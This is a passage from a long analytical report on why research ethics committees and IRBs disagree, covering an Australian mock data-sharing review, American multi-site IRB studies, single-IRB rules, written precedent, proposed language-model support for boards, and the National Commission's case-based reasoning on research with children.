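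The national code, NHMRC's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* (2025), sets nine criteria for waiving consent, and a committee must be satisfied that all are met. Among other things, the research must be low risk, its benefits must justify any risk of harm from not seeking consent, privacy must be adequately protected, and there must be no known or likely reason to think participants would have refused. It must also be "impracticable" to obtain consent, for example because of the quantity, age or accessibility of the records.

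The code does not define "impracticable". In ARDC's *Same Data, Different Decisions*, an article from the research data body that supported the study, Lisa Eckstein asks whether it means that contacting people is impossible, expensive or just burdensome for researchers. ALRC's *Impracticable to seek consent* reports that a hospital ethics committee raised the same problem in an earlier law reform inquiry. The committee said that researchers and ethics committees found the word confusing, and it proposed "unduly burdensome" instead. OAIC's *Permitted health situations*, the privacy regulator's guidance on a related exception in privacy law, is a little firmer, stating that some expense or extra work does not by itself make consent impracticable.

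By that standard, the mock application's point about staff time was weak. A better reason in the application was that a phone call might distress parents whose child had since died or become disabled, because that harm would fall on the parents rather than on the researchers' budget.

### Two versions of the application

The team invited 188 committees, and 34 agreed to take part. Half received a version of the request in which the original consent form let parents choose whether researchers could use their data in "future related studies". In the other version, the form didn't mention future research, so the researchers asked for a waiver. Sixteen committees then dropped out, leaving six with the consent version and twelve with the waiver version.

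| Original consent form | Approved | Rejected | Asked for changes | Pairs agreeing | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to related research (6 committees) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 20% |
| Silent on future research (12 committees) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 46 of 66 (70%) | 27% |

With the silent form, the ten committees that asked for changes make 45 agreeing pairs, and the two that rejected the request make one more. With the consent form, two committees reached each of the three verdicts. That makes three agreeing pairs, the fewest possible for six committees choosing among three verdicts.

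The easier application divided the committees more. Committees had little room to approve the silent form outright, because they had to be satisfied on nine criteria and the application lacked a complete list of the data items, so the obvious response was to ask for more information. With the consent form, a committee that had no other worries could realistically approve the project immediately, but a committee that thought someone might identify the mothers still had reason to worry. None of the six expressed doubt that the new project was related to the old trial, so their disagreement must have been about something else. The higher agreement on the silent form may also be shallow, like the English committees' agreement on provisional opinions.

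### Did the wording change the verdicts?

The executive summary, CT:IQ's *Clinical Research Data Sharing Frameworks*, states that committees were "significantly less likely" to approve the request outright when the form was silent. In the statistical sense, they were not. Suppose that the form made no difference and that two of the 18 committees would have approved either version. The chance that both would happen to be among the six with the consent form is

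(6/18) × (5/17) = 0.098

or about one in ten. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty.

An exact test on all three verdicts together gives a lower p-value, about 0.03, which is some evidence that the two groups behaved differently. But that result partly reflects the wider spread of verdicts in the consent group. Two of its six committees rejected the request, compared with two of twelve in the silent group, and it is hard to see why evidence of consent would make a rejection more likely.

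The comparison has other weaknesses. The summary describes the versions as randomly assigned and differing in one respect. According to the full report, however, the team assigned them alternately, and its appendix shows that the covering letters also differed. The letter in the consent version asked for a waiver as a fallback, in case a committee thought the new project was not related. It said that 203 parents had agreed to related research, out of a planned 250 families, but did not mention anyone who had chosen the other option. It also gave 2008 as the year funding for the 2018 trial ended, an error that the other letter does not contain. These differences gave careful readers of the consent version a few extra reasons for doubt.

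The dropouts matter more. Eleven of the 17 committees assigned the consent version never returned a review, compared with five of the 17 assigned the silent one. If one of those five had returned an approval, the figure of 0.10 would have risen to 0.22. The wording probably affected some verdicts, since it determined whether a committee needed to grant a waiver, but 18 reviews are too few to measure the effect.

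Fewer than one in ten of the invited committees returned a review, and those that withdrew cited heavy workloads and staffing problems. An overworked committee may well review applications differently from one with time for a voluntary exercise, so these verdicts don't reliably show how often Australian committees in general would approve such a request.

A mock review also has limits that a better response rate would not fix. The committees knew it was an exercise, and Warren and colleagues suspected some had treated it as a test of their ability to find problems. The team had built known difficulties into the application. As in most of the English exercises, no researcher was there to answer questions. The study also stopped at the first response, so nobody knows how many of the twelve requests for changes would have ended in approval.

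### Where the reasoning split

Warren and colleagues sorted the committees' comments into 47 themes, of which 11 came up in at least half of the reviews. They also recorded whether each comment was favourable, which Trace and Kolstoe had not done in England. This revealed disagreement that a count of themes would have missed. Whether the data were really "de-identified" was one of the most widely shared themes, but 35 per cent of the comments on it accepted the researchers' claim and 35 per cent disputed it.

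Two committees given the consent version both accepted that the new project was related to the original trial, but they reached different decisions. One approved the request and considered the Privacy Act inapplicable because the data were de-identified. The other rejected it. In its discussion, someone asked whether a combination of illness, hospital admission, demographics and location might identify a participant, and someone doubted how informed the original consent could have been at such a stressful time.

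The worry about identification was reasonable. Only about 3,500 babies are born very preterm in Australia each year, and a mother's age, the place and date of the birth and the baby's complications could quickly narrow down which baby a record describes. ARDC quotes a parent who said "I can see him in the studies" about a son whose gene variant has about 20 known cases in the country.

Committees also disagreed about the benefit of sharing data. One considered reuse a positive good because it spares other families from taking part in a new study at a very hard time. Another wrote that it did not approve of people outside the department looking at data. A committee with that policy would refuse almost any sharing request, regardless of its benefits and risks.

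Reviewers disagreed about practicability. One committee member thought there was "no way" that researchers could go back to the original participants, while a reviewer elsewhere thought it feasible to contact all of them. A third view was that contact might be possible but that few parents would reply after so many years. The reviewers differed partly in their predictions and partly in how much effort they thought a researcher owes a participant. Few committees discussed the question explicitly, though, and only three of the nine waiver criteria came up in at least half of the reviews. The records ranged from full transcripts to a single paragraph, so some committees may have considered criteria without recording them. One committee that received the silent version said the criteria had not been met but did not say which, so the applicant would not have known what to correct.

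The committees disagreed partly about their own job. One asked whether it was a "protector of human participants or commentator on scientific design". Another wondered whether it was approving the whole project or only the release of its own hospital's data. A few raised matters outside the code, such as who would be named as an author. Several objected that the researchers still held the data after five years, but this objection was mistaken. Nobody had promised to destroy the data, and Scheibner and Eckstein (2025) explain in *Responsibilities for the Secondary Sharing of Clinical Trial Data in Australia* that researchers should keep clinical trial data for at least 15 years.

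The committees had little sense of how unusual they were. In a survey after the review, all of them expressed some confidence that other committees would reach the same decision. Only two of the 18 approved the request, and they tended to be the most confident. The committee whose themes overlapped least with those of the others was also highly confident.

### How much local variation is worth keeping

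The team did not want every committee to reach the same verdict. Vanessa Warren told ARDC that ethics review should leave room for local decision-making, cultural specificity and the context of the research, as long as committees share an ethical framework and the same understanding of the law and the national code. McWhirter and Eckstein also accept that there can be "justifiable differences of opinion", but they say a decision may be unreasonable if the committee went beyond its remit, did not assess the proposal objectively against the law and guidelines, or lacked the right expertise.

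This argument is strongest for Indigenous data. One committee asked how the project would meet the code of ethics for research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, since the data probably included some of them. A committee that serves a large Aboriginal community could reasonably insist on community control over the data, even if another committee would not think to ask for it. Scheibner and Eckstein recommend that specialist Indigenous committees decide such cases. Local knowledge could also justify more caution about patients being identified in a small town, where neighbours may know whose baby was born at 27 weeks.

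But every committee in this study was judging the same fictional hospital and the same mothers. Local circumstances can't explain why committees disagreed about whether the data were identifiable or whether contacting the 250 families was feasible. They also can't justify the mistake about destroying data or the comments on authorship. The argument could cover differences in how much weight communities give to privacy compared with research. Some of the split over benefit may reflect such differences, although a committee that applies a rule against ever sharing data outside a department can't weigh privacy against research.

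Variation also causes a practical problem here that it doesn't in England, where one committee decides for the whole country. Under the mock protocol, each contributing study would need approval from its original committee. More than 50 studies were eligible, so which parents were included in the final analysis would depend partly on which committees approved the request.

Applicants and the public have few ways to challenge such differences. McWhirter and Eckstein point out that Australian institutions must handle complaints but need not offer an appeal, and that committees' decisions are not publicly available. The national code requires institutions to publish summaries of projects that received a waiver, but not of refusals, so a researcher trying to show that a committee was unusually strict would have little to compare it with.

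### The guidance that followed

CT:IQ turned the findings into a set of guidance documents, most of them dated December 2025, and ARDC announced the finished set in 2026. *Clinical Research Data Sharing Frameworks Projects* lists a short toolkit, a glossary, Scheibner and Eckstein's longer account of the law, and a guide to ethics submission and review that draws on the benchmarking study. A new version of the account of the law, *Responsibilities for the Secondary Sharing of Clinical Trial Data in Australia* (2026), followed in April.

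CT:IQ's *Clinical Trial Data Sharing Toolkit* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of original consent form. If the form ruled out reuse of the data, researchers must go back to the participants. If it didn't mention reuse, they need new consent or a waiver. If it allowed future sharing, whether they can reuse the data depends on how strong the consent was and how well the new project fits it.

Scheibner and Eckstein address the two questions that most clearly divided the committees. They treat identifiability as a matter of degree and advise people to presume that a dataset is identifiable until shown otherwise. Removing names is usually not enough to prevent re-identification, and artificial intelligence tools that link datasets are increasing the risk. A committee that followed this advice would need more than the mock application's assurance that re-identification was impossible. They also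 suggest that consent may be impracticable if seeking it would place undue hardship on researchers, invalidate the results or harm participants. These criteria give committees better questions to ask, but committees can still disagree about when hardship becomes "undue".

They also try to settle the argument about the committee's role. A committee should ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether the research treats participants with respect. The data custodian, the person or organisation responsible for the dataset, makes the final decision on access and can refuse to share data that a committee has cleared.

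None of this guidance is binding. Committees must work from the national code, but the new edition that NHMRC brought into effect on 23 June 2026 still does not define "impracticable". Scheibner and Eckstein's principles also cover only research and expressly exclude other uses of trial data, including training machine learning models. A hospital that wanted to train a model on the same mothers' answers outside a research project would need other guidance.

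## American review boards and their use of past decisions

The committees in the Australian exercise knew they were reviewing a mock application. American researchers have had less need for mock applications, because until recently a trial at forty hospitals often needed approval from forty institutional review boards. Each board made a real decision about the same protocol, so researchers could collect and compare the decisions.

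### One protocol, many boards

One such trial compared two ways of setting a ventilator for patients with acute lung injury. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman et al., 2001) surveyed the boards at 16 participating institutions and examined the consent forms they had approved. One board waived informed consent altogether, five allowed consent by telephone, and three let prisoners enrol. Whether to enrol prisoners is a clear value tradeoff. Excluding them protects people who may not feel free to refuse, but it also keeps them out of a trial that might help them.

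Federal regulations list the basic elements of informed consent, and only three of the 16 consent forms contained all of them. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. Most of these gaps look like carelessness rather than moral disagreement, a distinction Angell and colleagues drew when they compared English committees.

All 16 institutions took part in the trial, so the study could not detect outright refusals. *Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol* (2001) was better able to detect them, because it followed an asthma drug trial through 44 boards in 17 states. Eight boards approved the protocol with little or no change. The boards requested an average of 3.5 changes each, or about 154 in total, and 91 per cent wanted the consent form altered. But every board eventually approved the trial with the same eligibility rules,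 treatment and data collection.

Boards have also disagreed about how closely to look at a study. American rules let a board give some low-risk research "expedited" review, in which one or a few members read the application instead of the full board. Robertson, in *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, cites McWilliams and colleagues (2003), who reported on 31 boards that reviewed the same genetic study. The boards rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 gave it full review. Ten did not require the agreement of the children who would take part.

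Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for an observational study at 43 medical centres run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, and ten boards gave it expedited review. Thirty-one required full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for provisions that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them refused to drop the request. The process took 4,680 hours of staff time, or about 109 hours per site.

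Pairwise agreement puts these results on the same scale as the English and Australian ones.

| Decision | Boards | How they split | Pairs agreeing | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator trial: waive consent | 16 | 1 yes, 15 no | 105 of 120 (88%) | 47% |
| Ventilator trial: telephone consent | 16 | 5 yes, 11 no | 65 of 120 (54%) | 47% |
| Ventilator trial: enrol prisoners | 16 | 3 yes, 13 no | 81 of 120 (68%) | 47% |
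| Genetic study: type of review | 31 | 24 full, 7 expedited | 297 of 465 (64%) | 48% |
| Veterans Affairs study: type of review or refusal | 43 | 31 full, 10 expedited, 1 exempt, 1 rejected | 510 of 903 (56%) | 23% |
| Asthma trial: final approval | 44 | all approved | 946 of 946 (100%) | 49% |

The boards usually agreed on whether the research should happen but disagreed about its terms, which determined who could enrol, who had to consent and how.

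The published cases probably make American boards look worse than they are. *Ethics Outside the Box* notes that annoyed investigators produced much of this research, and a team whose protocol passed easily through forty boards would have had little to report. Still, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found the same pattern in the first systematic review of the American literature, published in 2011. Across 43 studies, boards differed over how risky a protocol was, what level of review it needed, and how researchers should recruit and pay participants. One board might assess a protocol within a week while another took more than 30 weeks.

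Abbott and Grady also found that none of the 43 studies had measured whether review protects the people who take part in research. If three boards admit prisoners to a trial and 13 do not, nobody can say which group chose better without evidence on what happened to participants, so making the boards agree might spread the worse choice.

Fernandez Lynch (2024), a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, lists official calls for better measures of the boards' performance in 1998, 2001, 2011 and 2023. The last came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. HHS quotes the GAO's recommendation that regulators examine ways to measure effectiveness, including peer audits of meetings and mock protocols. Mock protocols would work much like the English exercises, but they measure agreement more easily than protection of participants.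 A more direct way to measure protection would be to count boards' "catches", meaning problems that could have harmed participants if the board had not spotted them. *Current Projects* (2026), from AEREO, a research consortium that Fernandez Lynch co-chairs, lists a planned study of this kind.

### How a local precedent forms

The usual explanation for this variation is that some boards have more staff, time and training than others. The sociologist Laura Stark found a further cause by sitting in on meetings. In *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (Stark, 2012), she describes following three boards for a year, recording most of their meetings and interviewing most of their members. The boards often began with serious disagreements about a protocol but nearly always reached a unanimous vote by the end of the meeting.

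Members reached decisions by offering what Stark calls "warrants", or grounds for trusting an opinion. A member might cite a fact from a recent article, a personal experience ("my father would not understand this form"), or something learned from treating patients or running studies. The others adopted the view of the member whose warrant they judged best, which tended to be one based on professional experience.

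In the National Academies' workshop record *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, Stark adds that board members compared the protocol in front of them with cases they had already decided, which she calls "local precedents". They rarely reasoned from broad rules such as the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people.

Suppose a board receives its first request to obtain consent by telephone. Someone has to notice the problem, and *Behind Closed Doors* (Stark, 2011) finds that members identify new problems somewhat idiosyncratically, so a good deal depends on which members are present. One member worries that a frightened relative will agree to anything over the phone. An intensive-care doctor replies that many relatives live hours away and that, in her experience, they understand a careful call perfectly well. The others trust her experience, and the board votes ten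 to nothing to allow telephone consent if a second staff member listens in.

The minutes then record the board's decision as if every member had agreed. A year later, researchers on another study ask to obtain consent by telephone. Someone remembers the first study, and the board again asks for a second listener without repeating the argument. By the fifth study, the second listener has become a standard requirement of this board, and a new member who asks about it will be told that the board has always done it this way.

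A different board across town gets the same first request. Its most persuasive member is a nurse who once watched a family misunderstand such a call, so the board insists on a meeting in person, and it too follows that precedent from then on. Each board is now consistent with its own past decisions, but the two disagree about every study that uses the telephone.

A little arithmetic shows why steadiness within boards does nothing for agreement between them. Let each board have a 70 per cent chance of allowing telephone consent when it considers the question afresh. If boards start from scratch every time, two decisions match when both allow it or both refuse:

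0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58

Two decisions match 58 per cent of the time, whether they come from the same board or from two different boards. If every board instead repeats its first decision forever, its own decisions match 100 per cent of the time, but two boards still match only 58 per cent of the time, and any mismatch between them is permanent.

Perry's argument for following a possibly mistaken precedent supports treating like cases alike. But when each board follows only its own earlier decisions, it treats researchers at its own hospital equally but preserves unequal treatment between hospitals. New AI committees could diverge in the same way. A committee's first few cases would have no precedents, and whoever happened to speak with the most authority at those meetings might settle its practice for years.

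Stark sees nothing inherently wrong with reasoning from past cases, but she objects when boards apply site-specific precedents to a study with many sites, or stretch an old case to cover a new method that it does not fit. One remedy she suggests is "collegial review", in which people from the researcher's own discipline assess the protocol because they know how its methods affect participants. She concedes that this makes personal politics more likely to influence the outcome, and suggests that reviewers from other institutions could reduce the risk.

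Her evidence comes from three boards that she says were unusually open to being studied, though she also interviewed a national sample of board chairs. Real boards are also less consistent than the example suggests. In *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022), Andrew Hedrick, who analyses protocols for Ohio State University's boards, says that inconsistency cannot be eliminated even within a single board. For instance, reviewers may disagree about whether survey data that include a ZIP code are anonymous. Hedrick says that staff usually learn from researchers that a board has contradicted itself.

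Stark's account explains much of this, because the precedents are kept in members' memories. Boards whose members rarely change tend to develop inertia and look for fewer kinds of problems over time. On boards with high turnover, the people who remember the earlier case have left, so similar protocols are likely to get different decisions. Neither kind of board can easily check its memory. According to *Managing What You Can't Measure*, review boards have little access to their own earlier decisions and cannot learn from one another's reasoning.

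### One board for each study

The federal government's main response has been to stop several boards from reviewing the same study. Dove (2019) describes the requirement in *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule*. When a study covered by the Common Rule involves more than one American institution, all of them must rely on a single board's approval for the part that takes place in the United States. The federal agency behind the research chooses the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes. Exceptions apply where the law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, or where the agency documents that a single board would not suit the study.

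The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began applying a similar policy to the research it funds in January 2018, and the general rule followed in January 2020. An analysis of public comments found that 60 per cent of respondents opposed it. Institutions worried about losing local knowledge and about being sued over a study that an outside board had approved.

Pearl O'Rourke described to the National Academies workshop how an early network, NeuroNEXT, made central review work for trials in rare neurological diseases. Two chairs of the central board check whether a protocol is ready. The hospitals chosen for the study then report any serious local concerns, and the full central board reviews the protocol. Each hospital can then go ahead on the approved terms or drop out, but it can no longer rewrite the study. The network had about 25 member centres but needed 57 legal agreements, because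 many centres had several affiliates. After signing, some people still said the protocol had to have "our IRB stamp on it". O'Rourke thought central review could improve efficiency and perhaps quality, but she called a mandate for all multi-site research "unconscionable".

Accounts of the NIH policy in use are similarly mixed. Corneli, McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy*, quote investigators who were glad to have one set of documents and to change a protocol everywhere at once. But the board in charge could end up with more work. One interviewee recalled a minimal-risk study with 50 sites that all wanted their own approval letters and consent templates. Some institutions still ran "shadow reviews" of studies that another board had already approved. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic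 randomized clinical trials* reports a related problem from a large trial of aspirin doses, where central review without full reliance on the central board made it hard to keep the process simple, consistent and fast.

A more serious complaint in the interviews is that one board may miss something that one of many boards would have caught. An official described how one board out of 14 might notice a risk that everyone else had left out, after which the correction would spread to the other sites. "Less eyes can mean less opportunities to catch something," the official said. If each board has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the risk, and they look independently, the chance that at least one of the 14 notices it is

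1 − 0.90¹⁴ = 0.77

A single board would have only a 10 per cent chance of noticing the risk. Extra boards would help less if they all tended to overlook the same things, or if the board that noticed the risk told nobody else.

Dove takes the opposite view, accepting the evidence from researchers and policymakers that review by several boards gave participants no additional protection. He may be right, but the claim is hard to establish because, as Abbott and Grady found, nobody had measured how much protection even one board provides. The burden of repeated review is much easier to see, since researchers can count the hours and resubmissions, while a harm that an additional board prevented leaves no record unless somebody looks for it.

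Edwards, Stone and Swift raised a different objection in 2007: a single decision hides disagreement without resolving it. The nine-to-three split over opt-out consent in the English WHEAT exercise illustrates this. Suppose 100 similar trials were each proposed at 12 hospitals whose boards divided in the same way. If every hospital followed its own board, each trial would run at nine hospitals. If one board, drawn at random for each trial, decided for all 12 hospitals, about 75 trials would run everywhere and about 25 would not run at all. The average number of hospitals per trial would be the same, but the disagreement would now appear between trials instead of within them. It would be much harder to see there, because no two studies are exactly alike and each would have only one decision.

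*Ethics Outside the Box* reaches a similar conclusion, saying that central review of multi-site studies would "mask the real issue". A recent American dispute, described in *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent*, supports the point. It concerns trials that randomly assign patients to one of two treatments already in common use. Some boards read draft federal guidance from 2014 as meaning that random assignment always adds more than minimal risk, which rules out a waiver of consent. Others have approved such trials with a waiver. A single-board rule ensures that all the hospitals in one trial get the same answer, but that answer still depends on which board reviews the trial.

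The rule is still defensible because it has practical benefits. A trial needs a common protocol, and patients gain little when 20 boards each reword the consent form. But the rule also removes one of the best sources of evidence on how boards differ. Robertson called multi-site trials a "gold mine" for the study of discretion because many boards were judging an identical proposal and their decisions had real consequences. When one board reviews each study, researchers who want that comparison have to go back to mock protocols.

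Dove finds reassurance in Britain about the loss of local views. His research there found considerable uniformity of practice among committees, which he credits to strong national leadership and support from the people in the system. The English exercises are a reason for some caution, since committees following the same procedures still disagreed about the same applications. Dove also doubts that the United States has the national structure that made the British committees more uniform.

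The rule may nevertheless spread to trials of drugs and devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own regulations for these trials, many of which receive no federal money. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a single-board requirement for them. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up clinical research, makes "significant IRB reform" a priority and says that board approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can delay a trial by up to 13 months. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) describes the single-board requirement as a potential rulemaking, and BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that rulemaking can take more than a year. The government argues for the change mainly on grounds of speed and competition with other countries. Using a single board for each trial could help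 with both without making different boards' judgments more consistent.

### Writing precedents down

If boards already reason from past cases, they could at least record them and look them up. Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto built a "decision bank" for this purpose. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes how the bank sorts the hospital's decisions by issue, such as consent, study design and privacy. A board member with a question about telephone consent can look for earlier answers, even from reviews of studies on quite different diseases. Only people inside the institution can use the bank, whereas New Zealand's Ethics Application Repository, at the University of Otago, is open to the public.

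In the telephone example, a private bank would help each board stay at 100 per cent agreement with itself after its members changed, but agreement between boards would remain at 58 per cent. A shared bank could raise agreement between boards, because the nurse's board would see what the doctor's board had decided and why before deciding, though it might still refuse.

Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, tried to work out what an entry in such a bank should look like. They wanted a documentation tool for writing summaries that covered what mattered in the decision (comprehensiveness), represented it accurately (validity), were easy for a later board to find (searchability) and did not take too long to write (efficiency). The team began with comparative effectiveness research, which compares treatments already in use and includes the kind of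 trial that has divided boards over waivers of consent.

The team tested several ways of summarising past decisions, and none satisfied all four criteria. The work was harder than they had expected, probably partly because the criteria conflict. A full and accurate account of a long discussion takes time to write, while a quick one may leave out the fact that decided the case. The source material was also poor. Seykora and colleagues say that boards lack robust documentation of their decisions, and Stark's minutes, which presented a divided board as speaking with one voice, show how much can be lost. Someone reading the file a year later may learn that the board required a second listener on the call, but not which fact persuaded it.

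Fernandez Lynch, a member of the team, concluded that boards need to write the summaries as they review each protocol. This should make the entries more accurate, because the people who made the decision can still say why they made it. It also moves the work onto boards that are already busy, and the next step was to find out whether they could manage it.

Five years after the pilot, that question is still open. In autumn 2026, AEREO listed the precedent project as in progress, including research on what helps or hinders individual institutions. Its *Publications and Completed Projects* records the 2021 pilot but no later trial of the method. Written precedent could plausibly make boards more consistent, and a fair amount of experience shows that it is difficult to write, but the pilot did not test whether boards with a bank of precedents would agree more often. Researchers could test this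 with a simple experiment in which they give two groups of boards the same mock protocol, let one group search a bank of earlier decisions, and compare both the verdicts and the reasons.

### Arguments over publication

Boards could keep a shared bank private and exchange summaries only among themselves. In *Opening Closed Doors* (2018), Fernandez Lynch argues that boards should publish their decisions. Publication would help researchers predict what a board will want, let outsiders examine how boards use their power, and give scholars something to study besides waiting times and membership lists. It might also improve the decisions, since a board that has to write down its reasons may find that those reasons are incoherent. Fernandez Lynch points out that researchers can publish their own correspondence and approved consent forms without waiting for the boards.

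The bioethicist Robert Klitzman had made a related proposal in 2015. He compared the boards with courts and suggested that published decisions could grow into a body of case law. Terms such as "minimal risk" would gradually get their meaning from the cases in which boards had applied them. Other bodies already work partly this way. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions on disputed content, and Microsoft draws on earlier guidance when it reviews sensitive uses of AI.

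Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Stark notes that researchers often hesitate to share current protocols because a protocol can reveal a company's research plans or an academic's unpublished idea. Klitzman would black out the sensitive parts. Another option is to publish after the study ends, but the precedents would then be older when other boards first saw them. Publishing only approved studies would spare researchers the embarrassment of a public refusal, but it would leave out many of the cases that later applicants could learn the most from.

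Maryland shows that some openness is workable. Under state law, anyone can ask a review board for the final minutes of its meetings, and the board must make them available within 30 days, with confidential or privileged passages removed. Outsiders can therefore learn more than they can in England, where the public sees a summary and an outcome. But how well the minutes record a board's reasons depends on who took them, and they may show the same false unanimity that Stark found in her boards' records.

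The workload objection to publishing decisions is stronger than supporters of publication have sometimes suggested. *Ethics Outside the Box* argues that boards already keep minutes, letters and consent forms, so the only extra document would be the decision itself, and an outside organisation could handle publication. But the later pilot found that a usable account of the decision was the difficult part to produce. Boards could release their existing records with little extra work, but writing decisions that another board could use as precedent would take much more.

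Critics also fear that published precedents would make boards rigid. A board might copy an earlier answer to protect itself, even when a new study differed in an important way. The standard reply is that a board can depart from a precedent if it explains why, as courts sometimes do. *Ethics Outside the Box* adds that boards' current flexibility does not seem to reflect local values, because boards in the same area vary widely. Robertson makes a similar point about the idea that boards are "laboratories" trying out different approaches. The comparison holds only if someone can see what each board is doing and whether it succeeds.

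These replies deal with rigidity inside one board better than with copying between boards. A note in *Opening Closed Doors* brings in Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about when the number of people who hold an opinion is evidence that the opinion is right. It requires that each person is more likely than not to be right and that they form their views independently. Suppose there is a right answer about telephone consent and each of three boards has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If they decide independently, the majority will be right with a probability of

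0.70³ + 3 × 0.70² × 0.30 = 0.784

If the second and third boards follow the first, all three will agree, but the chance that they are right falls back to 70 per cent. A researcher who saw three matching published decisions would probably be more confident than that. Shared precedent can therefore increase agreement while making it weaker evidence that the boards are right. Members could limit this problem by writing down a provisional view before looking at the bank of past decisions.

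This worry is justified only if boards now make independent and fairly reliable judgments. Stark's account suggests that a board's practice may go back to one confident speaker at one meeting, in which case its independence offers little protection. If boards published their reasons, other boards could at least see that speaker's argument, and a researcher or patient group could point out its flaws. On balance, the case for publishing written reasons is stronger than the case for requiring boards to follow them.

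### Language models as a board's memory

Software might do some of the searching and summarising that made precedent so laborious to use. SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB* is an interview with Joel Seah, first author of a paper proposing language models built for ethics review. Such a system could screen applications before a meeting and summarise protocols. More ambitiously, it could compare a proposed decision with earlier ones and, if the decision departed from them, prompt the board to reconsider or give additional reasons. For example, a board about to refuse telephone consent would see that it had allowed this five times before.

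Seah belongs to AEREO and is helping with its follow-up work on precedent. He prefers the term "decision summary" because "precedent" might suggest that boards must repeat their past decisions. He thinks a board should be free to depart from an earlier decision for good reasons and to disregard one it now considers mistaken. Institutions would need to audit their stored decisions for bias and flag the doubtful ones before a model used them. To tell whether a board had been too cautious, they would need something to compare its decisions with, and he suggests a national database of anonymised decisions.

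The proposal is a design, so it cannot show whether the system would make boards agree. The system's effect would probably depend on whose decisions it searched. A model that searched only one board's decisions would make that board follow its own precedents more closely, right or wrong, but the board would disagree with other boards as much as before. If many boards used the same model with the same bank of decisions, they might well agree more, but some of that agreement would come from the model and not from separate judgments about the study.

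Seah worries most that board members will defer to the system. They may take a fluent, confident recommendation at face value, a tendency called automation bias. In Stark's meetings, the member with the most convincing professional experience usually persuaded the others, and a model that could cite every earlier case might easily gain the same influence. Seah thinks some deference could be justified if a system proved accurate and the board had little ethical expertise of its own, since a short compulsory training course does not make members experts. But he says boards should not treat a model's displayed reasoning as a complete explanation of its output before purpose-built tools have met accepted standards of accuracy and reliability.

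Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, reports that review boards have started to receive protocols written partly by AI. Thomas Harter, who chairs a board at Emplify Health-Gundersen, says its members became suspicious when applications did not sound right or accurate. Some protocols also departed from the institution's expected format.

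## The US National Commission: agreement on cases without agreement on principles

Much of the mandate of American review boards comes from another committee. In 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research to draw up ethical guidelines for research on people, with particular attention to groups such as children and prisoners. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians. Its statement of principles, *The Belmont Report*, grew out of four days of discussion in February 1976 and monthly meetings over nearly four years.

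The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, a consultant to the Commission, came to believe that principles had contributed very little to its decisions. He said so in his 1981 essay *The Tyranny of Principles* and in a lecture to Canadian lawyers a year later.

### Toulmin's account

Toulmin (1982) recalls in the lecture *Equity and Principles* that the commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, although many onlookers had expected a "Babel of rival opinions". They never split along the line between scientists and non-scientists. This near-agreement lasted as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with clearer ones. When they asked which principles justified the result, Catholics cited Catholic principles and humanists cited humanist ones, and they "could not agree why they agreed about it". Jonsen and Toulmin (1988) give the same account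 in *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Jonsen was one of the eleven commissioners, so the account doesn't rest on Toulmin's memory alone.

Toulmin concluded that the commissioners' particular judgments could hardly have been based on principles, because the commissioners were surer of those judgments than of any principle. He thought that appealing to principles had, if anything, weakened the recommendations by making the members look more divided than they were. He came to suspect that each member instead used principles to reconcile the group's conclusion with his or her own wider commitments.

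### Research on children

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Children* (1977) is a good test of this account. Young children cannot give informed consent, but without research on them, doctors will go on giving them untested treatments. Some standard procedures for newborn babies had already proved dangerous. Protecting the children in a study therefore puts other children at risk.

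The commissioners found two classes of research fairly straightforward. The first was research with "minimal risk", meaning the risk that healthy children meet in daily life or at a routine check-up. It could go ahead with the parents' permission and, from about the age of seven, the child's own agreement. The second was research on riskier treatments that might help the children who received them. The commissioners thought a review board should judge such a treatment as a doctor would, by comparing it with the alternatives, including doing nothing.

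The hard cases were studies that carried more than minimal risk and offered the child no benefit, such as taking an extra sample of spinal fluid from children with leukaemia purely to learn about the disease. Some commissioners wanted to forbid all such research. Others answered that a ban would stop much valuable research while sparing the children involved only a minor extra risk.

The majority noted that parents already let their children ski and play contact sports, which carry more than minimal risk for a questionable benefit, and that a child with leukaemia has similar procedures as part of treatment. It settled on three conditions: the risk must be only a minor increase over minimal, the procedure must resemble what the child already undergoes because of the illness, and the knowledge must be vital to understanding or relieving that illness. The extra spinal sample might meet these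 conditions for a child with leukaemia, but it would fail for a healthy child, who doesn't otherwise have spinal fluid taken.

For anything riskier, such as testing a vaccine during an epidemic, the Commission wanted a national board and the head of the federal department to decide, after public comment. Six commissioners preferred to have that argument "not over a hypothetical case, but over an actual situation", which clearly endorses the reasoning from cases that Toulmin favored.

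The votes also support his account. Nine of the ten recommendations passed unanimously, and the one on the hard class passed nine to two. The report acknowledges that members "preferred different statements" of the rationale, and it prints two long ones, one signed by five commissioners and the other by six.

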